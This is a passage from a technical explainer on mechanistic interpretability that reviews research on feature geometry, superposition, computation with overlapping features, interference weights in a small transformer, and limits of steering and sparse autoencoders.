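The best-known example of informative angles between features is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, some of the plots showed the days or months arranged in a circle in calendar order.

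Engels and colleagues treat such a circle as a single two-dimensional feature. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. Their revised superposition hypothesis describes an activation vector as a sum of many irreducible features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace. These subspaces may each have several dimensions, and they are quasi-orthogonal to one another.

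They also tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 such questions and 125 of 144 similar ones about months. The researchers then replaced one day's point on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation vector at that word to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did, so the circle carried most of the information that later layers used. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model uses it this way.

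The activation vectors for the seven days don't determine whether the circle is one curved feature or several correlated ones. We can write the weekday part of h as (cos θ)a + (sin θ)b, where a and b are perpendicular and θ is a multiple of 360°/7. We can also describe it as seven on-off features in the same plane, with overlaps of 0.62 between neighbouring days and −0.90 between days three apart. Both descriptions give the same seven vectors, but they suggest different origins for the circle and different meanings for the points between the days.

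Correlations are enough to produce a circle. Prieto and colleagues got one from twelve on-off features for the names of the months. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle for word embeddings. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how many months apart they are. Each row of the co-occurrence table is therefore the previous row shifted by one place, and the principal components of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The two slowest waves trace a circle, and faster ones add ripples. The predicted shapes matched both word embeddings and the internal vectors of a large language model. The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, which they attribute to the many other words that vary with the season.

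Other circles arise because a computation needs them. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so the inputs had no useful correlations. The network still represented the numbers by sines and cosines. The researchers call these value-coding features because a direction holds a quantity, whereas a presence-coding feature indicates that something is present, such as the word "cat". Another network learned to give the compass direction from one US city to another with 97.9% accuracy. Its accuracy was still 93.2% when the researchers removed everything except the two directions that held the cities' coordinates. Removing only those two directions reduced accuracy to 22.4%.

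The other test is whether points between the days on the circle represent times between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation vector toward Sunday and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but disagreed with that interpretation. Clock times moved the vectors by at most 6.3° around the circle, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved them about as far. Pushing a vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

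Gupta and colleagues also wrote sentences in which the day could be either of two. The activation vectors moved inward along the line from the centre to one of the days, not along the arc between them. When the researchers steered steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, with little change near each day. They conclude that the circle consists of seven discrete states. Weekdays are themselves discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

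Correlations in text can explain why the days form a circle, and the replacement experiments indicate that some models use the circle's plane in their computations, but there is little evidence that the arcs between days mean anything. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) allows for such cases by describing an activation vector as a sum of points from nearly perpendicular sets, some curved and some straight. Unrelated groups of features would then be nearly perpendicular, while related features within a group could overlap heavily.

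### Removing what two words share

If related words overlap because they share a component, removing that component should separate them. This is the idea behind partial orthogonality as Jiang and colleagues define it. Their example is "eggplant" and "tomato" with "vegetable" removed. One can also remove a whole set C of vectors by subtracting from each word's vector its projection onto the span of C (all linear combinations of vectors in C), then check whether the remainders are perpendicular.

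Partial orthogonality and a small cosine can each occur without the other. The eggplant and tomato vectors had a cosine of 0.5 but were partially orthogonal given "vegetable". In contrast, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are perpendicular, but removing their components along (0, 0, 1) leaves (1, 0, 0) for both, so the remainders have a cosine of 1. Two vectors can therefore have a small cosine even when they are similar in one component, because another component can cancel that similarity.

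Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on the text embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They chose nine categories of ten words each and removed the embedding of each category's name in turn. Cosine similarities between words in that category fell more than those between words in other categories. One understandable exception was that removing "food" also reduced the similarity among beverages.

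They also looked for small sets of words whose removal leaves a target word perpendicular, on average, to the rest of the vocabulary. The average remaining cosine was 0.345 with only one candidate word and 0.008 when choosing from ten. Jiang and colleagues settled for an average near zero, a much weaker condition than every cosine being near zero, because with 49,815 words and far fewer dimensions, a word's embedding usually lies in the span of the others. Making its remainder perpendicular to the remainder of every other word would then require removing the whole vector, leaving nothing to compare.

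### Which inner product?

All these cosines depend on the choice of coordinates. In the two-neuron layer, the French feature points along (1, 0) and the question feature along (0, 1). If we replace every activation vector (x, y) with (x + y, y), the French direction stays at (1, 0), but the question direction becomes (1, 1). The angle between them falls from 90° to 45°, and their overlap rises from 0 to 0.71.

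The network can still compute exactly the same thing. If the next layer used the weights (p, q), changing them to (p, q − p) preserves the result, because

p(x + y) + (q − p)y = px + qy.

The readout for French changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which still gives zero for the question direction. The interference vᵢ · wⱼ stays the same for every readout and feature, while the cosine between feature directions changes. In general, multiplying h by an invertible matrix D, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, changes the Gram matrix from WᵀW to WᵀDᵀDW. But no D can make more than m directions perpendicular, so some overlap is still unavoidable when there are more than m features.

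Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, changed the coordinates of the activation vectors just before the final linear layer of two image classifiers and adjusted that layer to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average in a network for handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one for small colour photographs. In both networks, roughly eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours stayed among its ten nearest.

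*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that a claim about a model must at least hold under the changes of coordinates that the architecture allows. An attention layer scores pairs of positions by the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Any invertible change to the queries can be undone in the keys, so the cosines between queries can change while the model computes the same function. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there. Many transformers also rescale the stream by its length before each layer uses it, and a rotation doesn't affect this rescaling but a stretch does. The coordinates learned in training are therefore less arbitrary in some parts of the model than in others.

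The overlaps between directions at a language model's output are quite arbitrary. The probability of each next word depends on the dot product of the final activation vector with that word's output vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that multiplying the output vectors by an invertible matrix A and the activation vectors by the inverse of A's transpose leaves all the probabilities unchanged, though it can change the overlaps.

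Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, therefore choose an inner product (a generalised dot product) by what it says about meaning. Their causal inner product is zero for any two concepts that are causally separable, meaning that each can vary freely without the other. A word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman are an example. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives the working formula as

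⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀΣ⁻¹b,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary.

The same method, applied with the covariance of activation vectors, undoes the distortion in the two-neuron layer. If the strengths of French and question are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the changed vectors (x + y, y) have a covariance matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and the inner product defined by this inverse is zero for (1, 0) and (1, 1).

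But this result depends on the strengths being uncorrelated. If their correlation is ρ, the recipe gives a cosine of −ρ, whatever directions the network used. With a correlation of 0.5, two features that a network placed at right angles would appear to have an overlap of −0.5. An inner product based on covariance partly measures correlations in the data, and it could hide the overlaps that Prieto and colleagues found useful.

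Experiments with LLaMA-2 by Park and colleagues supported the idea that the choice of inner product matters. Finding that separable concepts are nearly perpendicular is weaker evidence for their particular choice, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Random directions in a wide layer are also nearly perpendicular, so a more informative test is whether non-separable concepts overlap clearly more than random directions, as they should.

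### What a measured cosine can show

In a given coordinate system, a cosine well above that of random or unrelated pairs means that two directions share a component. That component could come from related meaning, lack of space or the method used to construct the vectors. For example, a component common to all activation vectors raises the cosine between every pair, so researchers often subtract the average vector before comparing them.

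A cosine near zero is even less specific. In the model of Karkada and colleagues, the similarity between two years falls off roughly as exp(−t/σ), where t is the number of years between them and σ sets how quickly the similarity fades. With σ at ten years, the similarity is 0.007 for years 50 apart and 0.00005 for years 100 apart, so both pairs look unrelated despite the difference in distance. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that, under certain assumptions, cosines reflect a feature's geometry through the shortest paths along its curve. If so, a chain of small steps between neighbouring points is more informative than a single comparison across the whole curve.

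A probe and a steering vector are also hard to compare, because a change of coordinates affects them differently. In the two-neuron layer, the French direction and its readout were both (1, 0) at first, so their cosine was 1. After the change, the direction is still (1, 0) but the readout is (1, −1). Their cosine falls to 0.71, although the readout works just as well.

The harm an overlap does also depends on how often the features occur together. A cosine of 0.6 is harmless if two features never occur together, helpful if they nearly always do, and most harmful if they often do but vary independently. Testing whether a network relies on an overlap requires a causal intervention, such as steering one feature and measuring the effect on the other.

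## Computing with overlapping features

A layer that only stores features needs a readout that can recover them. But networks also compute new features from stored ones, such as "a French text about dogs" from "French" and "dogs". This takes neurons, whose weights have to determine which features to combine. A network can run out of neurons and weights long before it runs out of nearly perpendicular directions.

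### Absolute values with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU neurons can do this for one input, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three inputs and six neurons, the trained network used exactly this solution.

They then trained networks with 100 features of decreasing importance and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. On dense data, each neuron was dedicated to a single feature. On sparse data, features shared neurons, and the networks still computed useful approximations. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay dedicated while others became highly polysemantic.

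One arrangement they traced makes the interference lopsided. A neuron receives x₁ with weight 2 and x₂ with weight −½, and feeds output 1 with weight ½ and output 2 with weight 2. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's value is 2, which adds the correct 1 to output 1 but a spurious 4 to output 2. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, its value is ½, which adds the correct 1 to output 2 and only a spurious ¼ to output 1. With weights of equal size, the interference would be 1 in both directions. Another neuron strongly suppresses output 2 when x₁ would raise it, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

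### All pairs at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) worked out how far sharing can go on a harder task, computing the AND of every pair of d on-off features. The AND is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), so the obvious network has one neuron for each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion neurons for a million features.

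Their construction shares neurons between pairs:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1, so that its value is positive only if at least two of its features are active.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the values of all the neurons connected to both.

For example, take a million neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 1%. Any two features then have about 100 neurons in common. When ten features are active, the average over those 100 neurons is typically:

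| Active features in the pair | Correct AND | Typical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.08 |
| One | 0 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.004 |

The errors come from other active features that happen to connect to the same neurons. If French is active and dogs is not, a neuron they share stays at zero unless it also connects to one of the nine other active features, which happens about 9% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 easily separates this case from the one where both are active. If ten of a million features are active at random, this threshold will almost certainly give the right answer for all 500 billion pairs.

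The formal guarantee covers every input with up to k active features, so it requires more neurons. For a fixed k, a width proportional to log⁸(d)/ε² keeps every reading within ε of its correct value. This width grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸(d) is already about 25 billion for a million features. The theorem describes growth at very large sizes and doesn't give a practical estimate of the neurons needed.

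It also assumes that each feature arrives on its own input line. If the features already overlap in the previous layer, every neuron has to read them from that overlap and picks up cross-talk. Suppose ten million features share a million dimensions, with ten active. A neuron connected to 1% of the features adds up 100,000 readings with typical cross-talk of 0.003 each, so the combined error is about 1, as large as the signal. For overlapping inputs, the theorem of Hänni and colleagues gives a width of about √d/ε², ignoring powers of log d, while their abstract gives the larger figure d^(2/3).

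The construction works only when features are either on or off and few are on at once, and someone has to choose the readouts using knowledge of the weights. It also doesn't show that training finds such a solution. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a trainable version of the all-pairs task and reports dense circuits, whereas the construction's connections are sparse.

But even a network with random weights makes all these ANDs readable. Suppose features 1 and 2 enter each neuron with random positive or negative weights. The readout adds a neuron's value if its two weights have the same sign and subtracts it if they have opposite signs. If only one of the two features is active, the contributions cancel on average. If both are active, neurons with matching signs have larger values on average, so the total is positive. Hänni and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

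This is a problem for anyone who uses probes to find out what a network computes. A probe could detect "French and dogs" in a layer even if that layer never learned the combination and later layers never use it. The same effect might explain why researchers have successfully probed language models for arbitrary logical combinations of concepts.

### Why computing takes more width than storing

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved that computing with features can take far more width than storing them. Storing d′ features takes a width of only about log d′ if the number active together is fixed. The lower bound for computing is about √d′ for architectures that must be able to perform any task in a large family.

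In one such family, each task is a list of d′ pairs of features, and the network must output the AND of each pair in the listed order. In an even simpler family, the network receives d′ features and must output them in a specified order.

The proof counts tasks:

1. Fix the architecture, so that only the weights determine what the network computes. Different tasks then need different weights.
2. There are d′! ways to order d′ features, so the weights must contain at least log₂(d′!) bits of information, or roughly d′ log₂ d′.
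3. A fixed number of m × m weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds an amount of information proportional to m².
4. The width m must therefore be at least proportional to √(d′ log d′).

The gap becomes large as the number of features grows. The table compares the width that Vompa's formula gives for storing features with the minimum width for reordering them using one matrix of 8-bit weights. The storage widths are calculated for two active features at a time, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure.

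| Features | Enough to store them | Minimum to reorder them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 310 | about 1,500 |
| 1 billion | about 420 | about 60,000 |

The bound limits how much the weights can specify, not how much interference the network can tolerate. It holds for any activation function, whether or not the features overlap. Adler and Shavit conclude that parameter count is a good guide to how many features a network computes, and that a layer of width m can compute at most about m²/log m features.

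A particular task may need much less width than the hardest members of its family. For instance, leaving a million features in their original order takes almost no information to specify. Similarly, the all-pairs construction can use a width below √d′ because "all pairs" is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to encode a list. A language model also has to learn only one set of behaviours, so the bound applies to it only to the extent that those behaviours are as arbitrary as a random list of pairs.

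The bound on width also assumes a fixed depth and precision. Using ten matrices instead of one would reduce the minimum width for a million features from about 1,500 to 480. The bound is also weaker if the outputs can be in any order. Allowing occasional errors makes less difference, since the bound still holds if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half. Shi and colleagues note that this fraction counts only inputs that should turn on one of the listed outputs. Otherwise a network that always output zero could meet this limit, because most pairs of features are not on a short list.

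Adler and Shavit also give a construction with a width of about √d′ log d′, close to the lower bound. It gives each output its own random set of neurons, which receives both features in that output's AND. These "output channels" work well when each feature contributes to only a few outputs. For features that contribute to many, the construction instead gives each input its own set of neurons, much like the all-pairs construction. The full construction computes every AND exactly, but only when at most two features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the width by about k2ᵏ log d, and k2ᵏ alone is about 10,000 for k = 10. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found output channels in small networks trained on similar tasks.

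### Errors that build up over layers

A deep network computes new features from features that earlier layers computed only approximately. If each layer tripled the error in its inputs, an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.81 after four layers, and it would be hard to tell whether a feature was present.

On-off features make it possible to remove the error, because the true value is always 0 or 1. The function

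3·[ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)]

outputs 0 for any x below 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3, so it turns readings of 0.1 and 0.9 into exactly 0 and 1. But applying it to every feature separately would take at least one neuron per feature, which would undo the benefit of sharing.

Hänni and colleagues remove cross-talk errors with a correction layer that rounds sums of features. Each feature feeds a small random set of neurons, with random signs, and each neuron rounds its total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. If a neuron adds up readings of 100 features, and each reading is too high or too low at random by about 0.01, the errors add up to about 0.1, and rounding removes them. The next layer still picks up some cross-talk when it reads the corrected features, but the earlier errors don't carry over. The correction can fail if the combined error at many neurons exceeds 1/3, or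 if too many active features share a neuron.

With a correction layer after each computing layer, the network can imitate a deep logical circuit. If the circuit has n features per layer, at most k of them active, the network needs a width of about n^(2/3)k², ignoring logarithms, and twice as many layers as the circuit. The paper sketches a proof, which allows the network to fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Adler and Shavit also use thresholds to remove noise, so errors do not accumulate from layer to layer.

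All of this requires a gap between the readings for present and absent features. Hänni and colleagues show that without one, there may be no MLP layer that makes the AND of two features linearly separable, even if a threshold perfectly separates present from absent for each feature. Rounding destroys any information in a feature's strength, so it can't fully explain how networks compute with features that vary in degree.

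Some evidence suggests that language models perform error correction. Heimersheim and Mendel found that small disturbances to an activation vector barely change GPT-2 small's output. Hänni and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since other mechanisms could also make a network insensitive to small changes. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer disturbance experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that point to correction of specific features in large language models.

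### The compressed-computation dispute

Researchers have disagreed about whether even a small trained network computes more functions than it has neurons. The dispute began with a 50-neuron network that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025). Without sharing neurons between functions, the best obvious solution computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, which gives an average squared error of 0.0833 per feature on inputs where that feature is active. The trained network had a lower error. Braun and colleagues called the task "compressed computation" because they suspected that the solution might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

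Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of quasi-orthogonality. The original network stored its 100 inputs along random directions in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. Those directions have typical overlaps of about 0.03, and a direct connection carried the resulting cross-talk to the output. The neurons could therefore lower the loss by cancelling the cross-talk, which is a linear task, without computing any extra ReLUs. In mathematical terms, their target was

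y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. When they trained a network with M and then continued its training without M, its loss went straight back to that of the obvious solution. When they replaced the overlaps with random matrices, the loss fell as the matrices' entries grew to about 0.03, then rose as they grew further. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional subspace that M affected most. But a solution built by hand from M alone did not match the trained network's loss, so this account is incomplete.

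In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then found a version of the task in which sharing does occur. They removed the direct connection, so that M was zero, and trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of its square. The fourth power favours many small errors over a few large ones. For example, eight errors of 0.5 have a larger sum of squares than one error of 1 (2 against 1) but a smaller sum of fourth powers (0.5 against 1).

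The network again learned only half the functions when trained with squared error, but it learned all 100 about equally well with the fourth power of the error. A network that computes only half the functions had a fourth-power loss 28 times as high as that of the network that learned all 100, or 26 times as high with a constant offset added to the outputs it doesn't compute. Exponents from 2.5 to 8 all led to sharing.

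In the shared solution, each feature activates a particular set of five to seven neurons, its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10–12 codewords. The output weights decode each feature from its codeword. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by moving one feature's neuron values onto the codeword neurons of a second feature, whose codeword had the same length. In every case, the strongest output switched to the second feature.

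Low overlap between codewords mattered more than which neurons they contained. Two random sets of five neurons out of 50 share half a neuron on average, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.1. Networks built by hand from random codewords had 1.7 to 1.9 times the trained network's loss. Rearranging the codewords to reduce their overlaps brought this down to 1.12 times. The trained network's outputs are also systematically too small, which limits the false signals that an active feature causes in the many inactive outputs.

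This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, and the sparse codes resemble those in the all-pairs construction. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so the dispute is partly researchers revising their own results.) It is less clear when training does so. Squared error led to sharing in the absolute-value networks but not in the later ones, possibly because the absolute-value networks ended in a ReLU that could remove negative interference, while the later ones had a linear output. Language models use yet another loss and have many layers, so neither result settles what they do.

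### Connections that nobody needs

Computing with overlapping features also creates unintended connections between them. Suppose an earlier layer writes feature i along wᵢ and a neuron in a later layer reads the activation vector with weights v. The effective connection from the feature to the neuron is the dot product v · wᵢ. Researchers call this a virtual weight because the network doesn't store it separately.

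Suppose a later neuron should respond to French with a weight of 1 and ignore questions and dogs. In the two-neuron layer, the directions are (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for question and (0.6, 0.8) for dogs. No pair of weights meets all three requirements. Only the weights (1, 0) meet those for French and question, and they give dogs a virtual weight of 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) would remove the connection to dogs but create one of −0.75 to question.

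*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections interference weights. Unlike the cross-talk in a single reading, they remain in the network's description even when the features involved are never active together. They therefore make it harder to read a network's general rules from its weights, even for researchers who have identified every feature correctly.

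Olah and colleagues studied interference weights by reinterpreting the 2022 reconstruction model. A network that copies 100 features should ideally connect each feature only to itself. With only 20 dimensions, the virtual weights form the matrix WᵀW, whose off-diagonal entries are interference weights. If all the feature directions have length 1, the minimum total squared overlap implies a root-mean-square interference weight of at least 0.2.

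In two training runs from different random starting points, the network's useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights from one run did not predict those from the other. A second training run might therefore help to identify interference. But in a more complicated model, which computes ReLU(Ax + v) instead of copying its inputs, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would have discarded useful connections and kept some interference.

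Interference in such a case has two possible definitions. One compares each virtual weight with the weight an ideal network with enough dimensions would have. The other removes the weight and counts it as interference if the loss doesn't rise. Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, but *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) supports the basic idea. It used a learned ranking to remove interference weights from a similar toy model, and the loss fell below that of the intact model.

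### Interference weights in a small transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To replace its polysemantic MLP neurons with more interpretable units, they trained a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. They calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The model's 2.9 million parameters expanded to about 331 million virtual weights.

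In one example, the model correctly completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes a different token, "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect the weight has makes the prediction worse. The weight does little damage because other parts of the model usually outweigh it. The example is particularly convincing because the weight directly connects an input token to an output token, so a badly chosen set of learned features can't be responsible.

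Turner and colleagues measured two properties of the virtual weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

The size of a virtual weight was an unreliable guide to its importance. The largest weights for a feature that responds to Chinese text promoted pieces of Chinese characters, as one would expect, but the largest weights for a feature that responds mostly to the ends of French and other European words promoted Arabic script. Ranking weights by effectiveness worked better because the most effective ones were nearly all helpful, although helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the ranking.

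Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. (A nat is a unit of prediction error, and the model's training loss ended at about 3.33 nats.) But the remaining 30% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 99 million, 34 times the number of parameters in the original model.

A better test for interference would still leave the list too long. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, though many of these effects were tiny. The researchers estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but reaching 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million weights. They suspect that a different choice of features would give a shorter description. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have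 shrunk some of the harmful weights.

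## Whether trained networks store features this way

Much of the evidence so far comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. The argument that large trained networks also store features along overlapping directions has four premises:

1. The network represents many features.
2. Each feature has its own direction.
3. The features outnumber the dimensions.
4. The network can recover their values.

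If all four are true, the features are in superposition. Hardly anyone disputes that language models represent many features, but the number depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose a layer stores 20 on-off features along perpendicular directions. They have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and a linear readout with a threshold can detect any one of them. Counting each combination as a feature would give about a million features in 20 dimensions, even though none of the stored directions overlap. The argument for superposition therefore needs features that are not just combinations of others.

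Tokens are the clearest case of a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The small transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, so by the Welch bound at least one pair of token vectors must overlap by 0.06 or more. But the model's designers chose the size of the vocabulary, and only one token enters the stream at each position, which makes the tokens easy to tell apart. It is harder to show that a network has learned more features of its own than it can keep perpendicular.

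### Steering and feature directions

Steering is a common test of a supposed feature direction. It usually assumes that a longer vector means a stronger feature and that adding two vectors combines their features. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found counterexamples to both assumptions in ordinary language models.

Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors that made a model more likely to give a certain kind of response, such as one with negative sentiment, while penalising other changes to its predictions. A single direction steered the model toward a different task at each of four vector lengths. In another experiment, two vectors steered toward different tasks, but their sum steered toward a third, unrelated task.

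Later layers could produce this behaviour even if the model stores its features linearly. For example, the function

ReLU(x − 1) − 2ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

equals 1 at x = 2, and 0 whenever x is below 1 or above 3. With a few functions like this, each shifted by a different amount, a network would respond differently to different lengths of the same vector.

So a vector's ability to steer a model toward a task is poor evidence that the vector is a feature direction. The results are less informative about how the model stores features on ordinary inputs, since a vector found by optimisation may push the activations to places that no text would. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to consider other steering vectors, such as those from sparse autoencoders or from differences between average activations, more natural. Hewitt argues that anyone who relies on the distinction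 should define it precisely. That seems fair, and there is no agreed definition.

Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but disputes the stronger claim that linearity is reliable enough to build safety methods on. Like the circular representations of days and months, these experiments are evidence against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Superposition, however, requires only that many features be linear.

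### Phrases spread over several neurons

The best-known evidence for superposition inside a language model comes from experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in 2023. Their method, sparse probing, fits a linear probe that uses at most k neurons. With k = 1, it finds the single neuron that best detects a feature. If the probe works only with a larger k, the model may have spread the feature over several neurons. They probed for more than 100 features in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

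Some of these features were two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Models receive the words as separate tokens, so an early layer has to combine them. For each of 21 phrases, the researchers looked for neurons that responded to the phrase but not to either word when it appeared outside the phrase. They found many that did this almost perfectly.

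On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 would have badly misjudged what the neuron responds to.

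The researchers then added up the values of three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. For example, suppose each neuron has the value 1 for "social security" and up to 2 for hundreds of other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for any other phrase. This combination of neurons resembles the codewords found in small networks trained on compressed computation.

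A probe can need several neurons even when the model isn't using superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". The probe would fail with one neuron and succeed with three, although each neuron had a single meaning. This explanation doesn't fit "social security" well, because the other phrases that activate the neurons that respond to it are unrelated.

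It is harder to rule out chance. "Social security" is the AND of two tokens, and Hänni and colleagues proved that such combinations can be read even from a layer with random weights. Their proof averages over many neurons, so it would be more surprising for three neurons to separate the phrase almost perfectly by chance, but these three were the best of thousands. The experiment did not test whether later layers add up the three neurons' outputs.

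The study also did not count features, and its 21 phrases would easily fit in a layer with thousands of neurons. The claim that features outnumber neurons therefore depends on the plausible assumption that the model detects a large share of the common phrases in its training text. The weights also provide some indirect evidence. In roughly the first quarter of the layers, neurons tended to combine large input weights with large negative biases, as in the construction that stores any number of mutually exclusive features in two dimensions.

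The same models also seemed to have neurons with a single meaning, mostly in the middle layers, such as one that responded to French text. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French by an average of 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that broad features like a text's language are important enough to have their own neuron. They also note that proving a neuron has only one meaning is extremely difficult, because it might also respond to something very rare.

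### Why the number of latents is not a count of features

Sparse autoencoders appear to offer a more direct way to count features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues decomposed the 512 neurons in the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 latents. Many of these had clear meanings, such as DNA sequences or legal language.

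Researchers choose the number of latents before training. Bricken and colleagues chose more latents than neurons because they already believed that the layer used superposition. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic's summary of this work, compares the number to a "knob" for the resolution at which one views the model. A small dictionary with one latent for dogs and a larger one with a latent for each of several breeds could both describe the same activations.

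A larger dictionary can also fit activations better without finding more features. Suppose that part of the activation vector moves around a circle, as it might to represent the time of day, and that the autoencoder approximates each point with a single latent. With ten evenly spaced latents, the error can be as large as 31% of the circle's radius. With 100, it is at most about 3%. Adding more latents would keep reducing the error indefinitely, although the circle has only two dimensions.

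There is also the question of whether the latents' directions come from the network. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the learned directions with random ones and trained the rest of the autoencoder as usual. In a milder version, the directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. In one set of tests, the scores were:

| Latent directions | Share of variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing the model's output |
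|---|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Kept close to random | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The best constrained version trailed a fully trained autoencoder by 13.1% in explained variance, 1.9% in concept detection and 2.7% in editing. When detection could use five latents, it trailed by 3.0%.

These small gaps partly reflect weak tests. The editing score hardly distinguishes a good dictionary from a useless one. In another set of results, one random version scored 0.485 in editing even though it explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than guessing. The best constrained version in that set was only 1.1% behind the fully trained autoencoder on the same test.

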